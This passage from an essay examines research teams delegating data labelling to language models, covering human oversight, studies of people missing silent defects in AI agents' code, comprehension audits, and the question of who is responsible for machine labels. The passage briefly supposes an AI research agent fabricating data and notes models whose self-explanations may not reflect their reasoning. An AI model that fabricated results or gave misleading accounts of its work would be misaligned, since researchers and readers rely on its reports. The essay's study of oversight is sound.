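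That estimate is now out of date, because models and working habits have changed. Summaries also take more effort than labels, so workers have more reason to use a chatbot for them. On the other hand, labels are probably harder to police. A pasted summary shows up in the keystroke log and may have a recognisable style. A one-word label such as "hostile" is too short to have a style, and a worker who reads a chatbot's answer in another window and then clicks a button hasn't pasted anything. Prolific, a platform popular with academics, tells workers not to use language models in studies, but the ban is hard to enforce because detection methods have to keep up with every new model.

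Suppose the team in the invented study had bought its 500 validation labels from a crowd platform, and that a third of them came from a model with the same habits as the team's own. The two sides would then disagree on about 37 posts instead of 55. Agreement would rise from 89% to nearly 93%, and the corrected share of hostile posts would come out at about 25% instead of 23%. The paper would describe the labels as human and blind, and the professor would believe it. (The figures are illustrative. Workers who used a different model would copy only the mistakes that the two models share.)

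Asking annotators to explain a few of their labels in conversation might reveal more than detection software would, but nobody has established how well this works.

### When models settle the disagreements

When two annotators disagree, one label has to be chosen as the reference. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), by Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, describes a system in which a model makes that choice. The three work for Banting Health AI, whose software extracts details from clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out who may join a trial and which tests participants have at each visit. They tested the software on 23 protocols.

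A human expert first annotated the protocols by hand. But there were hundreds of details to find, and some protocols ran to more than 100 pages. Babaeipour and colleagues argue that even experts miss things under these conditions and that adding reviewers would cost too much, so they had a language model adjudicate. People review the model's low-confidence decisions and a random sample of the rest.

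The company's software scored 87.8% against the resulting reference labels, compared with 62.6% for general-purpose models. The researchers also used a model to do the scoring. They call the reference labels "expert-supported", which is accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that an expert had settled every label.

In this arrangement, people still choose what to extract, make the first annotations, decide the doubtful cases and check a sample of the model's confident decisions. Those decisions are final unless they fall in the sample, so the sample is the only planned step at which a person can catch a confident mistake. If a busy team made the sample smaller each year, people would check fewer of the model's decisions, but the reference labels would still be described as "expert-supported".

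Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, also automate the discussion of disagreements. They used four existing datasets, including cases from the European Court of Human Rights and transcripts of lessons, and took five labels from each. Two copies of a model labelled every item independently, then debated their disagreements for up to three rounds. When they reached agreement, they wrote a new labelling rule for similar cases. Both copies then relabelled the whole dataset with access to the discussions and the new rules.

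The two copies agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.85 for every label, but their accuracy varied widely. Measured against the datasets' existing labels, F1 ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 and averaged 0.68. The high kappa mostly shows that the model gives consistent answers, because both coders ran on gpt-4o-mini with its randomness set to zero for labelling. The same kappa would be reassuring if it came from two people who had worked independently. A newer model would probably be more accurate, but agreement between two copies of it would be no better evidence of accuracy.

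Kim and Mitchell also found that accuracy after the debates was higher where the debates ran longer and fewer of them ended in agreement. They think that arguing over borderline cases clarifies where a label applies, while models with the same training can converge too easily. The relationships were fairly weak, and the experiment does not show that longer debates caused the better labels, but the findings do give a team a reason to read the unresolved debates.

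The new rules need review too, because they change the codebook. If two copies of a model settle on counting sarcastic insults as hostile, the codebook then contains a decision that the professor should have made. The models in the experiment also produced far fewer questions than human coders do, and coders' questions were one way researchers discovered that a definition was incomplete.

### What do people inspect?

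People who stay involved may still check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this by having 36 people who knew some Python each complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by itself and returns finished work. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail in two, and contained a silent defect that the check did not detect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

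For example, one task was to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect:

| How far the participant got | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the automatic one | 65 |
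| Checked something that the task's requirements made risky | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect this way | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 (39%). So in 92% of attempts, participants could truthfully have said that they had checked the agent's work further, but the defect remained in most attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

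Participants who fixed a defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who didn't averaged 5.8. The share of silent defects fixed rose with skill, from 17% for the six beginners to 39% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came right after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. In their earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person described the same pattern: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

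The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects, so the percentages won't carry over to labelling, but the distinction between kinds of checking probably will. An assistant who rereads 30 posts and finds the labels plausible has done something like rerunning the supplied example. An assistant who knows that the codebook treats sarcasm differently from abuse, and searches for sarcastic posts to see how the model labelled them, is much more likely to find the problem.

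### Why practice disappears when it matters most

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its work. Automation takes over the routine part of a job and leaves a person to monitor it and step in when it fails. But the routine work gave that person the experience needed to step in. As the machine improves, its supervisor gets less practice, and the failures that remain are likely to be difficult.

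This argument applies well to labelling. A student who labels 2,000 posts learns how people on the platform joke, which insults are friendly and where the codebook is unclear. A student who joins after the model has taken over sees only the posts for which the model's confidence is low, so she has to judge the hardest cases without any practice on easier ones.

Evidence for the loss of skill comes mainly from outside labelling. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with software developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading code and finding mistakes in it, and weren't much faster on average. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a similar warning that if AI agents do the routine work of science, researchers may lose basic skills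 and newcomers may be less well trained. Nobody has yet followed students who label data for several years to see whether they lose skills.

The sheer volume of work can have the same effect on people who have kept their skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured volume in open-source AI projects, where programmers propose changes to shared code and others review them in public. From late 2025 to June 2026, regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code than in the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were in common use.

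People consistently reviewed about 80% of changes without detected AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use. But reviewers left far fewer comments per thousand lines over time. By June 2026, that rate had fallen to 46% of its early level for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for changes with it.

This could have happened without reviewers becoming careless. If they had made the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. This comparison is rough because the figures for code and comments cover different groups of contributors. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read closely and find nothing to say. Still, a project that reported only the share of changes reviewed would have shown almost no decline. A labelling team that doubles its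 data but keeps the same two reviewers could likewise report that the share of labels reviewed had barely changed.

### Testing whether anyone still understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test the people directly. Their comprehension audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. They designed it for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, where AI now writes most of the code, and it would work roughly as follows:

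1. Independent auditors with long-term access to the company follow its research and choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a new dataset. They choose some pieces at random and others because something suggests that people paid little attention.
2. The auditors study the code, results and records until they can question the team without relying on AI.
3. They call in the people responsible at short notice, so that nobody has time to catch up.
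4. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and what the results mean. They may use software to find and display material, but not to produce answers.
5. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect, and what counts is what the team understood when it approved the work.
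6. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has put the problem right. Repeated failures bring wider restrictions. The team can appeal.

If auditors choose at random, a modest number of audits could reveal a widespread problem, just as in a random audit of labels. If a quarter of the work is below standard, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% is below standard, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

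The proposal has weaknesses, several of which Bodkin and colleagues raise. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it, and teams may cram for the audits. Competing companies may weaken the audits. To keep staff from becoming scapegoats, the audits would grade teams instead of individuals, and companies could not discipline anyone over the result. No company has tried the scheme, so nobody knows whether auditors would agree on grades or whether teams that pass make fewer mistakes.

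A version for labelling could be much smaller. A colleague from another research group might ask the professor and her assistants to explain, without a chatbot, why the codebook treats sarcasm as it does, which posts the model tends to get wrong, and what happened to the posts the model refused to label. If they can't answer, they have lost some understanding of how their data is labelled, and the agreement score would not show that loss.

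### More papers and less understanding?

*Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett, argues that AI could bring a phase of science in which researchers produce more but understand less. Researchers may believe that they understand a phenomenon because a tool predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every possible question when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. They may also treat the tool as objective, though it reflects the standpoints of its makers and its training data. If many researchers rely on the same tools, whole fields could come to favour the same methods and questions, and their shared mistakes would be harder to see.

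Undefined labels are a small example. A team that asks a model to find "offensive" posts gets a precise percentage and may feel it has learned something about offensiveness, even though nobody on the team could say what the model counted as offensive.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) takes the danger seriously, citing research that documents both rising output and a narrowing range of topics. But it accepts for the sake of argument that AI will outperform people, and considers what researchers should then keep for themselves. Its position is closest to that of Botvinick and Gershman, who hold that humans should choose the problems and remain the ones who understand. On this view, delegation is acceptable as long as a person ends up understanding the result, a condition that is hard to meet in a study with 10,000 labels.

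A more optimistic reply is that scientists already use AI with care. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. The scientists followed about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did this more often when the request needed more expertise. In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

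All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the scientists had chosen to enrol. The one-third figure is also hard to interpret, because a scientist can check an answer carefully without typing anything, or ask for a revision without checking much. The survey result has little bearing on the argument of Messeri and Crockett, who expect output to grow but doubt whether understanding will grow with it. Liao and colleagues did not measure understanding.

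### What delegation could free people to do

Delegation can also improve human judgment by freeing time for it. People think less carefully after labeling hundreds of obvious posts. If a model handles those, the professor and her assistants can work on the codebook and the cases that are hard to classify. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, rewriting a single codebook more than doubled the agreement between three people and also helped several of the models.

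Many scientists want to divide the work along these lines. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute that develops AI models, interviewed 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Many would gladly leave processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and handling administration to AI. Some hoped to use the time saved for fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas.

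The researchers were more protective of their ability to check AI output. Several compared AI-generated answers with the original publications instead of trusting summaries, and they worried about confident answers with subtle errors and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. According to Ai2, researchers also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and which files it opened. The institute grouped their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

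Some of the scientists wanted to protect their own learning. An early-career biologist deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another scientist asked whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from producing it. The group was divided between excitement and concern about what role would remain for human scientists. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) noted that the interviews produced no single boundary for acceptable use.

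Seventeen people from one network of US researchers can't represent scientists in general, and what they want may differ from what they do under a deadline. It is unclear whether researchers put the time they save into better definitions. Few seem to have done so in the journal articles that Desai and colleagues examined, where only four of the 50 tasks had a prompt with a detailed definition. Without a comparable set of articles based on human labels, nobody can say whether earlier researchers did better.

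Desai and colleagues recommend that researchers label part of the data by hand even when a model will label the rest. The team can use these labels to check the model, and in producing them it has to work out which cases its concept covers. If the professor spent a few afternoons labelling posts with her assistants, they would also keep some of the practice that Bainbridge thought automation takes away.

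### Signs that judgment is leaving

A team can watch for signs that people have started approving labels without judging them. Every sign also has a harmless explanation, so it justifies a closer look but isn't proof by itself.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers finish quickly | The items are easy | Measured in programming: Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who missed silent defects spent about half as long |
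| Checks only repeat examples that already work | The examples cover the main risks | Measured in programming: this and other generic checks were all that participants did in 23 of 71 attempts |
| People review as large a share of the work as before but comment less | The work has become more routine | Measured in open-source software by Bodkin and colleagues; inferred for labelling |
| A category has a name but no definition | The team shares an understanding of it | Measured as a practice, in 29 of 50 tasks; inferred as a sign of lost judgment |
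| Reviewers accept nearly every suggestion | The model is nearly always right | Inferred, with support from the experiments on anchoring |
| The codebook never changes | It was already good | Inferred |
| Hired annotators match a model better than they match each other | The model is good at the task | Inferred |
| Nobody can explain a borderline label without asking a model | The person who knew has just left | Inferred; a comprehension audit would test for it |

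A blind sample makes the acceptance rate much easier to interpret. In the invented study, people who worked without seeing the model's labels disagreed with 11% of them. If reviewers who can see the labels change only 1% on similar posts, they are probably accepting most of the labels they would have disagreed with had they worked blind. If the team later adopts a model whose labels blind annotators disagree with only 1% of the time, careful reviewers would produce the same 99% acceptance rate.

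If a team keeps a list of the questions annotators raise, it is easier to tell whether people are still exercising judgment when the codebook hasn't changed. New posts bring new slang and new kinds of joke, so several questions a month, each with a recorded decision, suggest that people are still working out what "hostile" means. If the list stays empty through a year of new data, that suggests nobody is reading closely enough to have a question.

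## Can a researcher answer for labels that no person made?

Researchers have long relied on assistants, instruments and software, and when a finding they publish turns out to be wrong, they still have to explain and correct it. It isn't obvious why a model's labels should be different.

Astronomy is an extreme case. The ATLAS sky survey, which can detect a billion bright sources, photographs the sky night after night to find exploding stars, which are visible for only a few days to a few weeks. In *Computers can help us to do science, but they can’t understand it*, Stevance estimates that comparing one night's pictures by eye would take her a year. Astronomers therefore let computers do much of the sorting, but they still publish and defend their findings. Stevance accepts this delegation but holds that it always has drawbacks, which researchers should weigh against the benefits.

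### The delegation argument

In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, Pennock says that an author's job is less to write the text than to authorise the paper as a fair account of its evidence. If that is right, the professor in the invented study needs good grounds for vouching for the result, but she doesn't have to label any posts herself.

In *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, Kalin Stoyanov and Nina Ilieva develop this idea into a framework. They start with a lead researcher who defines the problem, gives the practical work to a human team, examines what comes back and decides what to publish. They then replace some of the team with language models, and finally all of it. The lead researcher still defines the problem, examines the evidence and decides what to publish, so in their view her responsibility is the same as before. They write the condition for presenting a claim $g$ as

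$$P(g) = 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; V(g) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ R(g) \neq \varnothing$$

$P(g)$ is 1 if researchers present the claim as scientifically warranted. $V(g)$ is 1 if people have completed the required verification. $R(g)$ is the set of identifiable people who take responsibility for presenting the claim, and it must not be empty. $O(g)$ describes who did the work, from 0 (only people) to 1 (only models). The condition is the same for every value of $O(g)$.

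Stoyanov and Ilieva say that the people in $R(g)$ must understand the essential chain of evidence and be ready to explain, defend or reconsider the claim, though they don't have to be able to repeat every technical step. For the professor, this means knowing how 10,000 posts became one percentage and what could have gone wrong in the process.

To answer for the labels, a researcher must therefore have had guidance control over the work, not just a name on the paper. The term comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold, roughly, that people are responsible for an action when it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. A person acting under hypnosis fails this test because a good reason to stop would make no difference. Stoyanov and Ilieva apply the idea to research, arguing that the lead researcher must be able to correct,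 repeat or reject the delegated work, and must respond to reasons for doing so.

To find out whether the professor had this kind of control, we can ask what she would have done if the 500 blind labels had shown that most of the model's "hostile" labels were wrong. The check gave her control over the result if she would have rewritten the prompt or dropped the study, but not if she would have published the 30% anyway.

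### How much checking completes the verification?

In the framework, verification is either complete or incomplete. Stoyanov and Ilieva require checks that suit the claim, but they set no threshold and leave measuring verification quality to future work. A professor who glanced at 20 posts and one who had 500 labelled blind could both declare that $V(g) = 1$.

The amount of checking needed depends on what the professor claims. The 500 blind labels are enough to support the corrected share of 23%, which is a single claim. If she presents all 10,000 labels as correct, she makes 10,000 claims, and people have verified at most 500 of them. This reading fits Stoyanov and Ilieva's requirement that checks suit the claim, though they do not discuss labelling.

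Their framework also covers what happened to the original 30%. In one of their examples, people complete the verification and find that the claim lacks support. The researcher may then replace it with a revised claim, which needs its own verification. In the invented study, the blind sample provides both checks, because it undermines the 30% and supports 23%. If the professor completed the check and printed the 30% anyway, she would meet Stoyanov and Ilieva's condition but still mislead her readers. They allow for this by calling the condition necessary but not sufficient.

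The professor also can't leave the checking to the journal. According to Stoyanov and Ilieva, authors who submit material they haven't examined pass part of their own work to the peer reviewers, whose job is to scrutinise a justification the authors have already given.

### Is a model like a student coder?

The professor is as responsible for a model's labels as for a student's, but she may not be able to check both equally lightly. Students and models differ in several ways that affect how far she can trust work she hasn't checked.

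A researcher can ask a student why he chose a label. If he marked a friendly insult as hostile, he may explain that the codebook doesn't cover sarcasm. A model will also produce an explanation on request, but Stoyanov and Ilieva cite research finding that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. People can misreport their reasons too, but a student who is unsure of a rule will often say so before anyone asks.

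A student can also decline to label a post in a dialect he doesn't know, or object that the category treats the dialect unfairly. A model may refuse to label an offensive post, but if it does so because of a safety rule set by its maker, the professor learns nothing about her codebook from the refusal.

A student who makes up labels also risks his job and his reputation, which gives him a reason to be careful. The professor can't hold a model to account in this way and can only stop using it.

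The most important difference for the data is that students don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose ten students label 1,000 of the 10,000 posts each, and one of them treats sarcasm as hostility. His mistake affects a tenth of the data, and his share of hostile posts will probably stand out from the others'. If a single model labels every post and has the same habit, the mistake affects all 10,000, and there are no other labelers to compare it with. Students who trained together can also share a misunderstanding, which reduces this advantage.

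For these reasons, who did the labelling matters more in practice than the formula suggests. It changes how much the professor needs to verify before she can responsibly present the claim, though it doesn't change who is responsible.

### Is it more like an instrument?

Pennock, with David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, compares AI research agents to a car's fuel pump. When a pump fails, it makes sense to repair or replace it, and blaming it would be pointless. The same is true of a model that mislabels sarcasm.

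The comparison is less useful for deciding how far to trust the labels. The maker of a thermometer usually states how accurate it is, and the buyer can test it against a known temperature. A general-purpose language model has no stated error rate for hostile posts, and Pangakis and Wolken found that its accuracy on one labelling task predicted little about its accuracy on another. There is also no existing standard to test it against, so the team has to produce one by having people apply the codebook.

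A researcher who rents a model also has less control over it than over an instrument in her own laboratory, because the company can change or withdraw it. Stevance warns that a price rise could make it too expensive for a research grant. She recommends starting with the simplest tool that works, because colleagues can more easily understand its limits. The professor could try a small classifier first, and move to a large model only if the classifier's specific failures call for one.

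### Why the model can't take a share of the blame

Pennock and his colleagues give three conditions for moral responsibility. The responsible party must have caused the outcome, must be a moral agent (a being to whom we can ascribe moral duties) and must have had a relevant duty. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage but is not a moral agent. The child's parent is a moral agent and had a duty to supervise. In their view, current AI agents resemble the child because they can cause things to happen but don't understand moral duties and have no inner motivation to follow them. They admit that philosophers disagree about this, and that future systems might qualify as moral agents.

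They also consider the objection that an AI agent may do so much of a project that no person has contributed enough to be an author. They answer that people should contribute more from the beginning. A late contribution, such as auditing the data, may sometimes be acceptable but is second best. On this view, the professor and her team are entitled to put their names on the paper partly because they wrote the codebook and designed the blind check.

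Pennock and his colleagues would hold a lead researcher responsible if an AI agent fabricated data, though they acknowledge that institutions don't usually hold her fully responsible for a student's misdeeds. They argue that otherwise nobody would be responsible, which they call morally indefensible. That is a good reason to want someone to be responsible, but it doesn't show that blaming her would be fair.

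### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that people can justly be held responsible only for what they could control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying how the machine will behave. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

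Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic.

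Part of Matthias's argument doesn't apply to the invented study, because a fixed version of a language model does not learn from the posts it labels, so its behaviour doesn't change during the work. But the professor can't inspect the model to find out how it will label a given joke, and she didn't decide that this one was hostile. Matthias may well be right that nobody deserves blame for that one label.

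Matthias discusses two possible solutions. One is to have an expert verify every output, but he points out that nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. The other is to rely on statistics, which he also rejects because a particular lift could still make a mistake even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance.

This is a good objection for the executive, or for someone whose friendly joke the model labelled hostile. It is much weaker against a published percentage, which is a statistical claim. A blind random sample can close the gap for the percentage, though the gap remains for single labels.

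The professor also had a choice that the executive lacked. She could have tested the model first or had people label a smaller set of posts. Matthias thinks society can't do without automated traffic control or medical diagnosis, but few studies of online hostility are too urgent to wait for tested labels. He also accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift without a proper warning about its dangers, even if it isn't responsible for what the lift does on a particular day. In the same way, the professor can be responsible for publishing labels from an untested model, even if she isn't to blame for any one of them.

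Companies have some of the control that researchers lack, since they can change a model without telling its users. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. The Hastings Center reports a proposal for research institutions to help by creating new roles, such as specialists who validate AI systems. A specialist could supply knowledge that the professor doesn't have, but the professor would still need to understand the test well enough to defend her result.

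### What if nobody understands the whole paper?

Scientists often accept results they can't check. The philosopher John Hardwig called this epistemic dependence. A researcher relies on evidence she doesn't have because she has good reason to trust that someone else has it.

Levy (2024) argues in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* that "radically collaborative" research has already made the usual account of authorship untrue. He draws on work by Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla on this kind of research, in which specialists at many sites each contribute something the others can't assess. For much of it, he argues, nobody can vouch for the whole paper, not even the lead author. If medical journals strictly applied their rule that authors must be accountable for all aspects of the work, many of the people they now list as authors would not qualify.

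Levy sees three ways to respond. Journals could drop accountability as a requirement, in which case AI systems might already qualify as authors. They could enforce it and exclude many people from authorship. Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution, which would change current practice least. AI systems still wouldn't qualify, because they can't answer even for their own part.

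The comparison with large collaborations doesn't fully excuse unchecked labels. In a clinical trial, the lead author may not have seen the patients, but a doctor at one of the sites has, and someone can ask that doctor what happened. If the professor accepts a model's label without checking it, she has no colleague who has read the post, so she has to test the model instead. Under Levy's third option, at least one author would then answer for the labels by explaining how the test worked and what the results were.

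Levy would probably object that this asks too little. He rejects a weaker version of accountability, in which an author only has to be able to set up procedures for checking the work, because a research coordinator could do that without taking part in the research. But the professor has to do more than arrange a check. To defend the 23%, she has to answer questions about the research itself, including what the codebook counts as hostile, why the annotators worked blind, and why a random sample supports a claim about the other 9,500 posts.

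### When the nearest person takes the blame

If nobody has full control, people may blame whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the accident mainly on human error, and the operators had made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the management had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that later set off the accident. Another is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Attention quickly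 turned to the safety driver, although a preliminary official report found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking did not work in self-driving mode.

A labelling team can create a moral crumple zone without meaning to. Suppose the professor gives an assistant one 40-hour week to review all 10,000 suggestions, or about 14 seconds per post. When a critic finds a mislabelled joke, the records show that the assistant approved it, but they may not show that the professor chose the model, displayed its suggestions and set a pace that made careful reading unlikely.

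Elish does not claim that operators are always blameless, or that every automated system treats them unfairly. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the software and its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known. For labels, a record of what the reviewers saw and how much time they had would help an investigator assign blame as fairly as in the Therac-25 case.

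### Do overseers feel responsible?

*Don't blame me* (2026) tested how people judge their own responsibility when a support system narrows their choices. The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed answers from 274 of them. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. Something went wrong in every video, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

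The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could choose from all six actions. For the others, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it treated as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine situations, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before rating their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

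Participants with only one available action felt significantly less responsible than those in each of the other groups. The groups with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another. The responsibility participants assigned to the drone's developer did not differ between groups. The abstract reports the same for responsibility assigned to the AI system, but the results section gives a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

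The group with one action also decided faster and made the best decisions, because the system had left only the right answer. Narrowing the choice to four or two actions did not significantly improve accuracy. In this experiment, the support helped only when it left people nothing to decide, which was also when they felt least responsible. Participants could still reject every action, but this made little difference because they did so in under 2% of decisions. The researchers consider this option a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone.

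The participants were not drone experts, nothing real was at stake, and they judged their own responsibility. The experiment doesn't show how much responsibility an outsider would assign them, or how much they deserved. It does suggest that a labelling tool with only an "approve" button could leave reviewers feeling that the labels are not theirs. A choice between "hostile" and "not hostile" might be enough to avoid this.

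But feeling responsible does not guarantee good judgment. The crowd workers studied by Schroeder and colleagues could choose any label, and their answers still moved strongly towards the model's. A design that makes reviewers feel more responsible without helping them find mistakes could even worsen a moral crumple zone, because the reviewers would blame themselves for errors that the design had made hard to see.

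### Can a rule about human review make things worse?

Rules that require human oversight can fail for the same reason. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and found evidence suggesting that people can't do the overseeing these policies expect. Green also found that the policies still make faulty tools look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm those tools cause.

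A journal could make the same mistake by requiring that people review every machine label. Teams would show reviewers the suggestions, collect their approvals and describe the data as human-verified. The requirement would make the labels seem more reliable, even though they might be little better than the model's own, and teams would have less reason to find out how often the model is wrong.

Green criticises policies that rely on a person to review individual decisions, and he proposes that institutions take over the main work of overseeing algorithms. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve these justifications before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

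Research has no close equivalent of the public vote, and a wrong count of hostile posts usually does less harm than a wrong decision about benefits or bail. But the demand for evidence applies readily to research. When authors state that people reviewed the labels, a journal could require them to report how many mistakes those reviewers catch on this task. A blind random sample avoids Green's main criticism because it does not depend on people correcting the machine one decision at a time.

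### Three versions of the invented study

The professor's position depends on how her team checked the labels. The table compares three designs, using the study's illustrative figures.

| Can she answer for... | No check | 500 random posts labelled blind | All 10,000 labels reviewed with suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| single labels? | No | Only for those people assigned | In name, but an approval may not reflect a judgment |
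| the procedure? | She can describe it, but has no evidence that it works | Yes, with a measured error rate | She can describe it, but not say how many mistakes the reviewers missed |
| the published claim? | Only for "the model labelled 30% of the posts hostile" | Yes, for about 23%, give or take 3 points | Not without a separate blind check |
| Who else shares responsibility? | Model provider, journal | Annotators, model provider, journal | Reviewers, model provider, journal |

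The professor can't responsibly present the 30% as the share of hostile posts without a check of the model's labels. She could still report how the model labelled the posts, which would be a reasonable finding in a study of the model. She is accountable because the journal can demand an explanation from her, but she has no evidence to offer. Pennock and his colleagues have argued that doing research with AI without reviewing its output is reckless, though they also want clearer guidance on how to distinguish recklessness from mere negligence.

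The journal shares responsibility if it publishes the figure as a measurement without asking for a check. The provider is responsible for what it promised about the model and for any change it concealed. It can't take on the professor's share of the responsibility, because it did not write the codebook or decide to publish.

With the blind sample, the annotators become responsible for following the codebook honestly. If one of them secretly used a chatbot despite the professor's reasonable precautions, much of the blame would be the annotator's, but the professor would still have to correct the paper. Suppose a user complains that the model labelled her harmless post hostile. If the post is one of the 9,500 that nobody read, the professor can have someone read it and change the label, but she can't explain why the model chose the original one. She should therefore not publish labels next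 to users' names, which would present each label as a claim about a person.

The full review may not be the safest design, even though a named person has approved or changed every label. A reviewer asked why she approved post 4,217 might truthfully answer only that the suggestion looked plausible. The percentage of hostile posts is also uncertain, because it depends on how many of the model's errors the reviewers catch. Based on the blind sample, the model's 10,000 labels contain about 900 false alarms and 200 misses. If reviewers catch 31% of both kinds and change nothing else, they will report that about 28% of the posts are hostile. If they catch 77%, they will report about 25%. The estimate from the blind labels is 23%, and without them the professor would not know that either figure was too high.

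She can fix this by adding a blind random sample to the review and using it to correct the percentage. If the blind labels differ greatly from the reviewed ones, that is also evidence that the problem lies in how she set up the review, and a reason not to blame the assistant whose name is in the records.
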